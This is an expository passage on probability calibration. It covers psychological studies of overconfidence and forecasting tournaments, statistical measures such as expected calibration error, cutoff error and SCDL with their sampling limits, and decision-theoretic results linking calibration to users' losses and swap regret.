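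Other remedies had mixed results. Warnings, clearer instructions and higher stakes made little difference. Asking people to write down why they might be wrong did help, perhaps because they remembered evidence they would otherwise have overlooked. But a later attempt within the Navy project, which asked for reasons both for and against, did not improve performance. Kadane and Lichtenstein eventually suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

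Later research supports the distinction between correcting stated probabilities and knowing the subject. Stone and Opel (2000) trained people who were judging slides of artworks. Feedback about their own performance improved their calibration but not their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Instruction about the art improved that ability without improving calibration. In terms of the Brier score, the feedback reduced miscalibration and the instruction increased resolution.

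### The bridge players

Expert bridge players, like weather forecasters, have shown good calibration. For *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), the psychologist Gideon Keren asked tournament players to state the probability that the declarer, the player who had won the bidding, would make the contract by taking the promised number of tricks. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

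Like rain forecasters, bridge players repeatedly face the same kind of question and soon find out the answer. They also have a reason to think about probabilities, because under the scoring rules it pays to bid for a difficult contract only if it is likely enough to succeed. Keren's experts had more practice than his amateurs, but they were also better at bridge, so the comparison can't show that practice at judging probabilities caused the difference in calibration.

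Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the study with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw, who made 2,318 predictions. The amateurs were poorly calibrated at both ends of the scale. Declarers made about 40% of the contracts that players had thought impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those thought certain or nearly so. Declarers made much the same predictions as their opponents, which counts against wishful thinking as the cause.

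At two of the tournaments, a few players drawn at random were paid according to the accuracy of their forecasts, with a top prize of 200 zloty, or about 46 euros. The payments made no difference. The researchers infer that the problem is people's ability, not their motivation, but concede that the payments may have been too small to matter or that the players may already have been trying.

### A field without a theory

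By 1976 psychologists had a large collection of calibration curves and few ideas about what produced them. Lichtenstein and colleagues called the literature, including their own experiments, "dust-bowl empiricism", and complained that much of it seemed to start with experimenters wondering what would happen if they tried this or that. They thought that training would improve only when researchers understood what goes on in people's heads when they assess a probability. Perceptronics later admitted that the 1982 review, like most of the studies it covered, was stronger on statistics than on psychology.

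Researchers had some ideas about why people fail to learn calibration from ordinary experience. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people do not naturally group past events by the probability they gave them. Without doing that, they cannot discover, for example, that only half of the things they were 90% sure of came true. People also misremember their forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth found that their students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that happened, and lower ones to events that did not. People who make this mistake will think they have little to correct.

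### Do the curves show a bias at all?

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people judge the reliability of their knowledge well, and that experimenters make them look overconfident by asking unrepresentative questions.

Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger. If they don't know the populations, they look for a clue, such as whether only one of the cities has a football team in the top division. In West Germany in 1988–89, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned this pattern from experience will choose that city with about 91% confidence, and will be right about 91% of the time if the experimenter draws pairs of cities at random. But people who write quiz questions like surprising answers. If they include too many exceptions, the clue might work in only 70% of the pairs, and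 a person with accurate knowledge of German cities will appear overconfident by 21 points.

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with selected questions and with pairs of German cities drawn at random. People were overconfident on the selected questions but not on the random pairs. When asked how many questions they thought they had got right in total, people did not show the overconfidence they had shown on single questions.

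Lichtenstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem in 1976, when they warned against "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, on which most people get the answer wrong and good calibration is impossible. They told the secretaries who chose the questions for the 500-question test to avoid these. The untrained group was still overconfident on that test by about 6 points, but this was well below the 15 points the researchers considered typical, which is roughly what Gigerenzer's argument would predict.

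Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised a different objection in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994). Someone whose underlying sense of confidence is perfectly calibrated may still be a little inconsistent when turning it into a number, and this random error is enough to distort the calibration curve.

In an invented example, a person answers 300 questions. Their underlying confidence is 0.5 on 100 of them, 0.7 on another 100 and 0.9 on the rest, and in each group they are right exactly that often. However, they sometimes report a neighbouring number by mistake. They report 0.7 for a quarter of the 0.5s and a quarter of the 0.9s, and they report 0.5 for a quarter of the 0.7s and 0.9 for another quarter. The 100 answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 then include 75 whose underlying confidence was 0.9 and 25 whose underlying confidence was 0.7. Only 85% of these answers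 are right, so the person looks overconfident. But if a researcher starts from the 100 easiest questions, which the person gets right 90% of the time, the average stated confidence is 0.85 and the same person looks underconfident.

The same reasoning explains part of the hard-easy effect. On the 100 hardest questions, the person is right half the time but states 0.55 on average. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff noted in 1980 that the effect could be seen as a form of regression to the mean. But random error of this kind cannot explain overall overconfidence, such as the 15 points in a typical study. In the example, it flattens the curve, but average confidence over all 300 questions is still 0.7, exactly the share correct.

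In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson challenged the evidence for the hard-easy effect. In a half-range task, where people can't state less than 50% confidence, someone who gets 40% of the questions right must appear overconfident, and someone who gets everything right can't. Researchers were also comparing accuracy with overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy, so any chance error in measuring accuracy pushes the two in opposite directions. When Juslin, Winman and Olsson allowed for both problems in a review of earlier experiments, the hard-easy effect almost vanished. They also found less overconfidence with representative questions than with selected ones, and the difference in difficulty couldn't fully explain the gap.

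Defenders of the original findings replied that random sampling does not always remove overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states and found them still overconfident, especially on topics where they had little useful knowledge. Overconfidence seems to depend on the subject matter as well as on how the questions are sampled.

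This dispute matters less to someone who relies on another person's probabilities than it does to a psychologist. People tend to consult experts about difficult questions rather than a random sample, and a clue that usually works may fail more often on the difficult ones. An adviser with no general bias can therefore be overconfident on the questions they are asked. The critics' arguments matter more to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because telling people to be less confident is bad advice if the overconfidence comes from the choice of questions.

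### What has held up?

Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and colleagues (1999) used randomly sampled questions to separate real bias from these statistical effects. In *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask*, they reported little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when people gave ranges. Overconfidence also varied by topic, but not with difficulty once they had removed the statistical effects. This evidence supports the reviews' finding about ranges more than their finding about two-choice questions.

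Professionals make the same mistake when they forecast ranges. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) studied ten years of stock-market forecasts by financial executives, and found that the market's return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore (2024) analyzed the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of American economists, and found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time.

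People have appeared better calibrated in forecasting tournaments. From 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a competition in which teams of researchers recruited volunteers to forecast world events. Moore and colleagues (2017) examined three years of forecasts from one team, the Good Judgment Project, covering thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and the gap was largest for the most confident forecasts. Training reduced overconfidence here too.

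Unlike the students in the early experiments, these volunteers had chosen to take part, could revise their forecasts as news came in, and received Brier scores when the events were settled. Because these differences occurred together, the result does not show which of them was responsible. It also provides little evidence about ranges, because most of the questions asked for the probability of a stated event, the form that had given better results in the 1970s.

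Intelligence analysts, whose estimates had helped prompt the research, have also done well. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found good calibration. The analysts erred mostly by being underconfident.

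## How is calibration measured, and how much data does it take?

The usual single-number summary of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the absolute gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the notation of Murphy's split,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|P_k - f_k|$$

Unlike the miscalibration term of the Brier score, it gives large gaps no extra weight.

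The formula can be applied directly only if the forecaster uses the same probabilities repeatedly. Otherwise, analysts group the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and the result depends on which bins they choose.

Wide bins hide errors, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The rain forecaster who used only 0.2 and 0.8 has an ECE of 0.10 if each value has its own bin, but 0.02 if a single bin holds all 100 days. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a more extreme example. On half of all days a predictor puts the chance of rain at 50.01%, and it never rains. On the other half it puts the chance at 49.99%, and it always rains. The ECE is 50.01%. But if one bin covered 45% to 55%, the measured error would be zero, because the average forecast is 50% and it rains on half of the days. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast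 is above 50% would still make the wrong choice every day.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault of making chance variation look like calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts, all very close to 0.5. With ten bins of 100 forecasts, the average gap between forecast and observed frequency will be about 0.04 by chance alone. With 100 bins of ten it will be about 0.12, and with 1,000 bins of one, about 0.5. The true error is zero in every case, so a reported ECE means little without the number of forecasts and bins.

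### How many forecasts are enough?

The size of these accidental gaps depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed frequency and the true probability. For n independent events that each have probability p, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose events forecast at 0.8 happen 70% of the time. If 0.8 had been the right probability for each, the standard error with 100 forecasts would be 0.04, so the gap of 0.1 is 2.5 standard errors. A calibrated forecaster would see 70 or fewer of the 100 events happen only about 1% of the time. With 25 forecasts, the standard error is 0.08 and the same gap is only 1.25 standard errors. A calibrated forecaster would see 17 or fewer of the 25 happen about 11% of the time, so such a result is weak evidence of miscalibration.

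Smaller gaps need far more data. At a forecast of 0.8, a gap of 0.1 reaches two standard errors with 64 forecasts, a gap of 0.05 with 256, and a gap of 0.01 with 6,400. These are minimums, because a poorly calibrated forecaster can look better by chance. If events forecast at 0.8 really happen 70% of the time, only about half of all samples of 64 will show a gap of at least two standard errors. A tester needs about 140 forecasts to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error.

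All of this is for one stated probability, so a forecaster who spreads their forecasts evenly over ten values needs roughly ten times as many forecasts. Testing the ten values separately also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of failing a calibrated forecaster, and the tests are independent, that forecaster will fail at least one of them 40% of the time.

### Letting the outcomes choose the bins

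The curve that looked so different with nine, ten or eleven bins used only 86 rain forecasts, from Niamey, Niger. Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed a way to draw a calibration curve without choosing bins. They assume only that the event's frequency never falls as the forecast rises, and fit the curve by monotone (isotonic) regression.

The procedure is simple enough to do by hand. Here are six invented forecasts, in order, with 1 for rain and 0 for none.

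| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Each outcome starts as its own group. It rained after the forecast of 0.3 but not after 0.4, so the frequency falls as the forecast rises, and these two merge into a group with a frequency of 0.5. That is still higher than the frequency of 0 at 0.6, so that forecast joins the group and the group's frequency drops to a third. The frequencies now never fall as the forecasts rise, so the procedure stops. No other corrections that keep the forecasts in order would have a better Brier score on these outcomes.

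Each flat stretch of the fitted curve works as a bin whose edges are set by the data. In one set of rain forecasts for Niamey from the European weather centre's ensemble, the procedure grouped all forecasts from 17% to 38%, and it rained after 12.5% of them. Forecasts from 40% to 81% formed another group, and it rained after 48% of those. In a later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the method was already well known for recalibrating forecasts, and that its use for drawing calibration curves is recent.

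The fitted curve still reflects luck, so Dimitriadis and colleagues add a band around the diagonal. They assume the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, generate random outcomes from the stated probabilities, fit the curve again, and repeat this many times. The band covers the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each point. A curve that goes well outside the band is hard to explain by chance. Halving the fitted curve's error takes about four times as many forecasts if the forecaster uses a few fixed probabilities, and about eight times as many if the probabilities vary continuously.

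Assuming that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises makes the curve more stable, but it can also hide miscalibration. In Hartline, Wu and Yang's example, rain always follows the lower forecast and never follows the higher one. Monotone regression would combine the two forecasts and estimate a frequency of 50% for both, so the curve would look almost perfect.

### Why a perfect forecaster can fail the test

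Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that, if users take forecasts exactly at face value, no measure can warn every user of what they might lose and also be worked out from a sample without assumptions about the shape of the curve. Their argument uses swap regret, which is what a user could have gained by consistently replacing each action they took with another.

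1. A forecaster's probabilities fall at random between 1/3 and 2/3, with no rounding, and each event happens with exactly the stated probability. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated.
2. In any sample, however large, every forecast is a different number. Each number has a single outcome, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and the gap is at least 1/3.
3. A user has to pick a number a, and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is the outcome. Their best choice is the forecast itself.
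4. Looking back, the user could have replaced each number with the outcome that followed it and earned the full payoff of 1 every time. The requirement to replace actions "consistently" rules nothing out, because the user took each action only once.
5. The user's swap regret on the sample is therefore the average squared gap. It is always at least 1/9, and it averages about 0.24.

Researchers call a measure actionable if it is at least as large as the swap regret of every user who takes the forecasts at face value, for payoffs between 0 and 1. They call it testable if its value on samples from a calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero as the samples grow. In the example, an actionable measure must be at least 1/9 on every sample, so it cannot be testable. Collecting more forecasts doesn't help, because each new forecast is a number that hasn't appeared before.

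Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that no method can recover the true ECE from a sample for every model and every kind of data. A second forecaster could issue forecasts that look just like the first one's, while the outcomes follow a hidden rule based on the forecasts' distant decimal places. Someone who knew the rule could predict every event, so the second forecaster's ECE is large. But if no forecast repeats and the rule is complicated enough, a sample from one forecaster looks like a sample from the other.

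The problem largely disappears for forecasters who round. A weather service that issues only multiples of 10% uses each value many times, so its ECE can be estimated in the ordinary way. Rossellini and colleagues prove a partial converse, that a procedure guaranteeing a low ECE whatever the data must usually produce forecasts with a limited number of values. That excludes many standard models whose output varies smoothly, including logistic regression.

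### Ways around the conflict

One response is to give up on protecting users and measure the distance from calibration, which can be estimated well from samples. This is the average amount the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. In the example with 50.01% and 49.99%, it is about 0.01 percentage points, since moving every forecast to 50% would be enough. But the person with the umbrella can still make bad decisions by relying on the original forecasts.

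**Cutoff calibration error.** Rossellini and colleagues keep a weaker promise to users. Their measure looks at every possible range of forecasts, adds up the differences between outcome and forecast within the range, and divides by the total number of forecasts:

$$\text{cutoff error} = \max_{\text{ranges } I} \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,p_i \in I} (y_i - p_i) \right|$$

For the rain forecaster, the range around 0.2 has a gap of 0.1 and covers 60% of the days, so it contributes 0.06. The range around 0.8 contributes 0.04 in the opposite direction, so the two ranges together nearly cancel. The cutoff error is the largest of these values, 0.06.

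The cutoff error suits people who act when a probability passes a threshold, such as a doctor who treats any risk above 80% as urgent and doesn't care whether a lower risk is 73% or 74%. When a user chooses between two actions, adjusting the forecasts could have reduced their average loss by at most twice the cutoff error, as long as the adjustment keeps the forecasts in order. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by noting that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

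The restriction seems to allow for systematic overconfidence and underconfidence in the usual sense, although Bairaktari and colleagues object that it leaves them out. Changing 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.7, for example, corrects the rain forecaster's overconfidence and keeps the forecasts in order. The cutoff error can miss a pattern that keeps reversing. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 values close to 0.5 equally often, and rain always follows the even-numbered values and never the odd ones. The ECE is about 0.5, but errors at neighboring values cancel, so the cutoff error is only about 0.005. How much this matters depends on the user. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a result by Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi that limits any user's swap regret to a multiple of the cutoff error. The multiple grows with the number of actions available, so someone choosing between two actions has much more protection than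 someone choosing among hundreds.

The sampling error of the cutoff measure shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of forecasts, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many forecasts. By a formula that Rossellini and colleagues proved, about 50,000 forecasts are needed to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. That figure allows for the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

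Bairaktari and colleagues propose that users round each forecast before acting on it. Rounding makes forecasts repeat, so the impossibility result no longer applies. The swap regret of every user who rounds in the same way is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts, with no restriction on the adjustments they might have made.

Choosing how finely to round the forecasts is difficult because using more bins reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. With m bins and T forecasts, these errors are about 1/m and √(m/T). Both are about 0.1 with 1,000 forecasts and ten bins, and about 0.01 with a million forecasts and 100 bins. The best achievable error is therefore proportional to T<sup>−1/3</sup>, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many forecasts.

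**Soft-binned calibration decision loss** (SCDL), the new measure in the 2026 paper, needs less data for the same kind of guarantee. It rounds each forecast at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the original forecast. On a grid of eighths, a forecast of 0.4 becomes 0.375 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. A tiny change in a forecast therefore changes the measure only slightly, whereas with ordinary bins it can move the forecast into a different bin.

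Let π<sub>j</sub> be the share of forecasts rounded to j/m and q<sub>j</sub> the frequency of the event among them. For a grid of m steps, the measure is

$$\text{SCDL}_m = \max_i \left[ \sum_{j \le i} \pi_j \left(q_j - \tfrac{i+1}{m}\right)_+ + \sum_{j > i} \pi_j \left(\tfrac{i}{m} - q_j\right)_+ \right]$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. In words, it takes a threshold between two grid points and adds up only the errors that put the observed frequency on the wrong side of it, then does the same for every other threshold and keeps the worst total. This is where the saving in data comes from. If a forecaster is calibrated, chance will rarely lift the frequency of events forecast at 0.2 above a threshold of 0.5, so only bins near the threshold contribute much noise. The ECE, by contrast, collects noise from every bin.

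The final SCDL is calculated from grids of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Each grid of m steps gets a value, the larger of SCDL<sub>m</sub> and the step size 1/m, and the final SCDL is the smallest of these values. For the rain forecaster it is 1/32, or about 0.03, on a grid of 32 steps. A user who rounds the forecasts to the chosen grid has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL, here 0.125.

| Measure | Which users does it protect? | Error on a calibrated sample of T forecasts |
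|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | All who take forecasts at face value | Need not shrink |
| Distance from calibration | No general guarantee | About T<sup>−1/2</sup> |
| Cutoff calibration error | Those who would adjust forecasts only in ways that keep their order | About T<sup>−1/2</sup> |
| Binned error, best number of bins | All who round first | About T<sup>−1/3</sup> |
| SCDL | All who round first | At most about T<sup>−1/2</sup> log T |

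No measure with this full guarantee can do better than T<sup>−1/2</sup>, even if the user is free to choose how to respond to the forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues prove this with a fair coin and a constant forecast of 0.5. The share of heads in T flips typically differs from one half by about T<sup>−1/2</sup>, so a user who had bet on the more common side would have done better.

### How the measures performed

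The experiments so far use simple simulated data. In Rossellini and colleagues' design, the true probability of an event blends a straight line and a U-shaped curve, and a logistic regression is trained on 500 cases. Its forecasts can only rise or fall steadily, so they get worse as the U-shape becomes more prominent. Over 100 runs, for a user who acts when the forecast reaches 0.35, a low ECE or cutoff error coincided with a small avoidable loss, but the distance from calibration was a poor guide to that loss.

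Bairaktari and colleagues reused this design to compare how much the estimates varied. SCDL had the smallest standard deviation in three of the four settings they tabulated. With an equal blend of the two curves, it was 0.006, against 0.015 for the ten-bin ECE and 0.016 for the cutoff error. SCDL has this advantage partly because it tends to give smaller numbers. Relative to the average estimate, it varied least only in the setting with no U-shape. With a pure U-shape, the cutoff error was much steadier.

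They also checked how well each measure tracked one user's swap regret. For the ordinary forecasts, ECE, SCDL and the cutoff error all tracked it closely. When they reversed the forecasts, so that 0.8 became 0.2, ECE still tracked the regret closely and SCDL did so moderately, but the cutoff error no longer did. The test put SCDL at a disadvantage, because the user did not round the forecasts as its guarantee requires. Even so, the results give an analyst with plenty of data little practical reason to abandon the binned ECE, and the case for SCDL rests mainly on its proven guarantee.

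### When one outcome settles the rest

The arithmetic above assumes independent events and can be badly wrong without them, as an extreme version of the earlier coin example shows. A forecaster is sure that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks the two equally likely. Before seeing any flips, the forecaster gives each of the next 100 a 0.5 probability of heads. The observed frequency of heads is certain to be 0 or 1, the largest possible gap from a constant forecast of 0.5. That gap is ten standard errors by the formula for independent events, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

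Weaker correlations between events also reduce the evidence that forecasts provide. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.1, 100 forecasts of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. The gap of 0.1, which is 2.5 standard errors if the outcomes are independent, is then only about 0.8 standard errors. At that correlation, no number of forecasts can provide more evidence than ten independent ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands also rely on cases being independent or at least interchangeable.

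Feedback solves the problem, since one flip reveals all the rest. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains why feedback also helps weather forecasters. Rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, but a forecaster who has seen today's rain has already taken it into account. To a coherent forecaster, a series of next-day events that were each forecast at 0.5 is just like a series of independent coin tosses. This doesn't apply to forecasts for many towns on the same day, since a single storm can bring rain to all of them before the forecaster gets any feedback.

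Answers on a general-knowledge test are linked more subtly, because the same person estimates them all, even when the questions seem as unrelated as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. Harrison argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) that people who are unsure of their own calibration should never treat two events as independent, because a surprise on one question is a reason to doubt their judgment on the next. Kadane and Lichtenstein noted that earlier experimenters had not tested whether people saw the questions as independent, but guessed that the findings of widespread overconfidence would hold.

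### Tricky questions

Collecting more data does not correct the bias from choosing surprising quiz questions, which Gigerenzer and colleagues complained about. Suppose someone is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, but the quiz writer keeps all 20 questions that fooled them and only half of the rest. They now have 40 right out of 60, or 67%, and look overconfident by 13 points, which is 2.6 standard errors. With ten times as many questions chosen in the same way, the gap would be about eight standard errors, so the extra data would only make the wrong conclusion look more secure. Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who get feedback expect to be calibrated on almost any selection of days. For this reason, his theorem excludes selections that depend on the outcome.

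A test can contain misleading questions even if the examiner didn't mean to trick anyone, and a low overall score is a warning sign of this. Dorst (2021), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asked people to compare the populations of pairs of American cities, such as San Jose and Seattle. On questions like this one, average confidence was 75%, but only 45% of answers were right. Dorst argues that such a low score is partly evidence about the questions, so we should expect even a rational person to look overconfident on them.

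An invented case shows how much this could matter. A person gives 50 answers with 80% confidence, and 70% of them are right. An observer who was 37.5% sure that the person is substantially overconfident should now be 78% sure. But if the observer also learns that the person got only half of the whole test right, and concludes that even rational answers would have done 10 points worse than their stated confidence, the same result should lower the observer's suspicion from 37.5% to 22%. The 10 points are an assumption, and the argument holds only if the low score is not itself a sign of poor judgment. Under those conditions, the diagonal of a calibration plot, where accuracy equals confidence, is the wrong standard for a test with many surprising answers.

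Questions about future events are safer, because nobody can pick the ones that will have surprising outcomes. This holds only if the tester fixes the list of questions in advance and counts every forecast. Dropping forecasts after the results are known again lets the tester select questions by their outcomes.

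## Why does a user of calibrated probabilities gain nothing by adjusting them?

A user's best decision depends on how often the event happens when the forecaster states a particular probability. If the forecaster is calibrated, that frequency equals the stated probability, so a user who changes the number replaces a correct figure with a wrong one. This is true for every user who has no information beyond the forecast, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

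### The argument in steps

Write q(p) for the true rate of the event on the occasions when the forecaster says p. Suppose that an action a is worth U(a, 1) to the user if the event happens and U(a, 0) if it does not. Someone who takes action a whenever they hear p will receive, on average,

$$q(p)\,U(a,1) + \big(1-q(p)\big)\,U(a,0)$$

The user cannot tell these occasions apart, so they do best by always taking the action with the highest average. Switching between actions would give them a mix of the actions' averages, which cannot be higher than the best one.

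A user who takes the forecast at face value does the same calculation with p in place of q(p). If the forecaster is calibrated, q(p) = p, so this user already takes the best action. Treating a forecast of 20% as 30% would either leave their action unchanged or move them to one that does no better on average. This holds for any values U, whether the user is a farmer, a surgeon or someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

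A user can gain by adjusting the forecasts if the forecaster is miscalibrated. Suppose that protection against rain costs c and getting wet without it costs 1, so protection is worth buying when the chance of rain is above c. A user with c = 0.25 who hears a forecast of 0.2 will not buy protection, but should if the true rate is 0.3. Whenever the forecast p differs from the true rate q(p), a user whose c lies between them takes the wrong action and would gain by adjusting the forecast. A user whose c lies outside that gap takes the right action anyway. Hartline and colleagues prove that no user can find a better adjustment than replacing p with q(p).

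### What the rain forecaster's errors cost

The overconfident forecaster in the 100-day example said 0.2 on 60 days, of which 18 were rainy, and 0.8 on 40 days, of which 28 were rainy. A user who trusts these forecasts and whose protection costs 0.25 a day buys none on the 60 days and pays 18 for the rain. They buy protection on the other 40 days for 10, so they pay 28 in total. If they had corrected the forecasts to 0.3 and 0.7, they would have bought protection every day and paid 25.

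The table gives the total cost over the 100 days for users with different protection costs. The last column is for a user who ignores the forecasts and either always or never buys protection, whichever turns out cheaper.

| Cost of protection per day | Acting on 0.2 and 0.8 | Acting on 0.3 and 0.7 | Ignoring the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 38 | 38 | 46 |
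| 0.75 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The forecaster's overconfidence does not harm the user with a protection cost of 0.5, who pays 38 with or without the correction and would pay 46 without forecasts. It harms only users whose protection costs lie between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8, all of whom would have done better to ignore the forecaster.

Users who fear rain more than most people do can account for that in the cost they assign to getting wet, without raising a calibrated forecast to be safe. If getting wet costs them 1.5 instead of 1, and protection costs 0.25, their threshold for buying protection falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, so they will buy it at a forecast of 0.2. If getting wet costs them only 1, treating a calibrated 0.2 as 0.3 makes them pay 0.25 a day to avoid an average loss of 0.20.

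### Squared error and the average user

Even a small error matters to users who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much water to release from a reservoir. In the simplest case, a user names a number and their loss is the squared difference between it and the outcome, as in the Brier score. By the same algebra that makes that score proper, naming the true rate q instead of the forecast p lowers their average loss by (p − q)². Averaged over all the forecasts, this gain equals the miscalibration term of the Brier score, which is 0.01 a day for the rain forecaster.

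The Brier score's miscalibration term also measures what users who buy protection lose by taking the forecasts at face value, if their protection costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a day when the forecaster says 0.2 and the true rate is 0.3, a user with a cost c between 0.2 and 0.3 loses 0.3 − c by trusting the forecast, and the other users lose nothing. The average loss over all users is 0.005. It is also 0.005 on days with a forecast of 0.8, so the average user loses 0.005 a day, which is half of the miscalibration term. In general, the average loss is half the squared difference between the forecast and the true rate, (p − q)²/2.

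### From Schervish to swap regret

In 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues called good calibration critical for optimal decision-making, but they gave examples rather than a proof. In 1983 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that users do at least as well with a forecaster's calibrated counterpart as with the original, whatever their costs. The counterpart is an imaginary forecaster who, whenever the real one says p, says q(p), the frequency with which the event happens after a forecast of p.

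Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) also contains a theorem connecting scoring rules with decisions. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein explains the idea by imagining a person who doesn't yet know which choices they will face. They can judge a belief by the average loss from all the decisions, good and bad, that they might base on it. Under some natural assumptions, this average is a proper scoring rule. Weighting every threshold equally gives the Brier score, and other weights give other proper rules.

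The theorem about counterparts compares a forecaster only with a corrected version of itself, so a calibrated forecaster can still be less useful than a miscalibrated rival. The second forecaster in the earlier example, who said 0.40 on 50 days and 0.52 on the other 50, was perfectly calibrated. A user with a protection cost of 0.5 would pay 45 over the 100 days by following that forecaster and 38 by following the overconfident one. With a protection cost of 0.25, the user would pay 25 by following the calibrated forecaster and 28 by following the overconfident one, so neither is better for every user. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) measures the largest advantage that one forecaster offers over another across all decisions, even if both are miscalibrated.

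In 1997, while studying games, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that players who act on calibrated forecasts end up with no swap regret, as Roth and Shi recount in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024). This means the players could not have gained by consistently replacing one of their actions with another, such as taking an umbrella every time they went without one. If every player in a game has no swap regret, their play over time forms what economists call a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody could gain from such a replacement.

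The converse also holds, so a forecaster is calibrated if and only if no user who trusts the forecasts has any swap regret. The condition has to cover every possible user, because a single user may take the same action after several different forecasts, and an error in one of them may then cause that user no swap regret. Suppose that on half of all days a forecaster says 0.1 and it never rains, and on the other half the forecaster says 0.4 and it rains 60% of the time. A user with a protection cost of 0.5 never buys protection. Switching to protection every day would cost more, so this user has no swap regret. But they would save money by reading 0.4 as 0.6 and buying protection only on those days. A user with a third option, such as a cheap raincoat worn only when the forecast is 0.4, could replace that action separately, so their swap regret could reveal the error.

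A weaker test checks only whether users would do better to ignore the forecasts. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues used it in 2023 to define U-calibration error. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example of what this measure can miss. A forecaster says 25% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always rains. No user would do better with a constant forecast of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. Yet a user with a protection cost of 0.1 buys protection on every dry day and would gain by treating 25% as 0%.

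### How much can a user lose?

Hu and Wu defined the **calibration decision loss** to limit how much a user can lose by relying on miscalibrated forecasts. A user's loss is the increase in average payoff they would get if each forecast were replaced with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. The calibration decision loss is the largest such loss for any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The restriction on payoffs only sets the scale, because a user with a thousand times as much at stake could lose a thousand times as much. The measure is zero if and only if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

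It is tied to the expected calibration error by

$$\text{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \text{calibration decision loss} \;\le\; 2\,\text{ECE}$$

The upper limit, twice the ECE, follows from a result by Kleinberg and colleagues. The factor of 2 comes from comparing any two actions as the chance of rain rises from 0 to 1. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the advantage of one action over the other changes linearly and stays between −1 and 1, so it can change by at most 2 over the whole scale. A user who trusts a forecast p takes an action that is best at p. Any other action has no advantage over it at p, so it can have an advantage of at most 2|p − q| at the true rate q. Averaging this bound over all the forecasts gives twice the ECE. The lower limit comes from the user with squared-error losses, because the average squared gap between p and q is never smaller than the square of the average gap.

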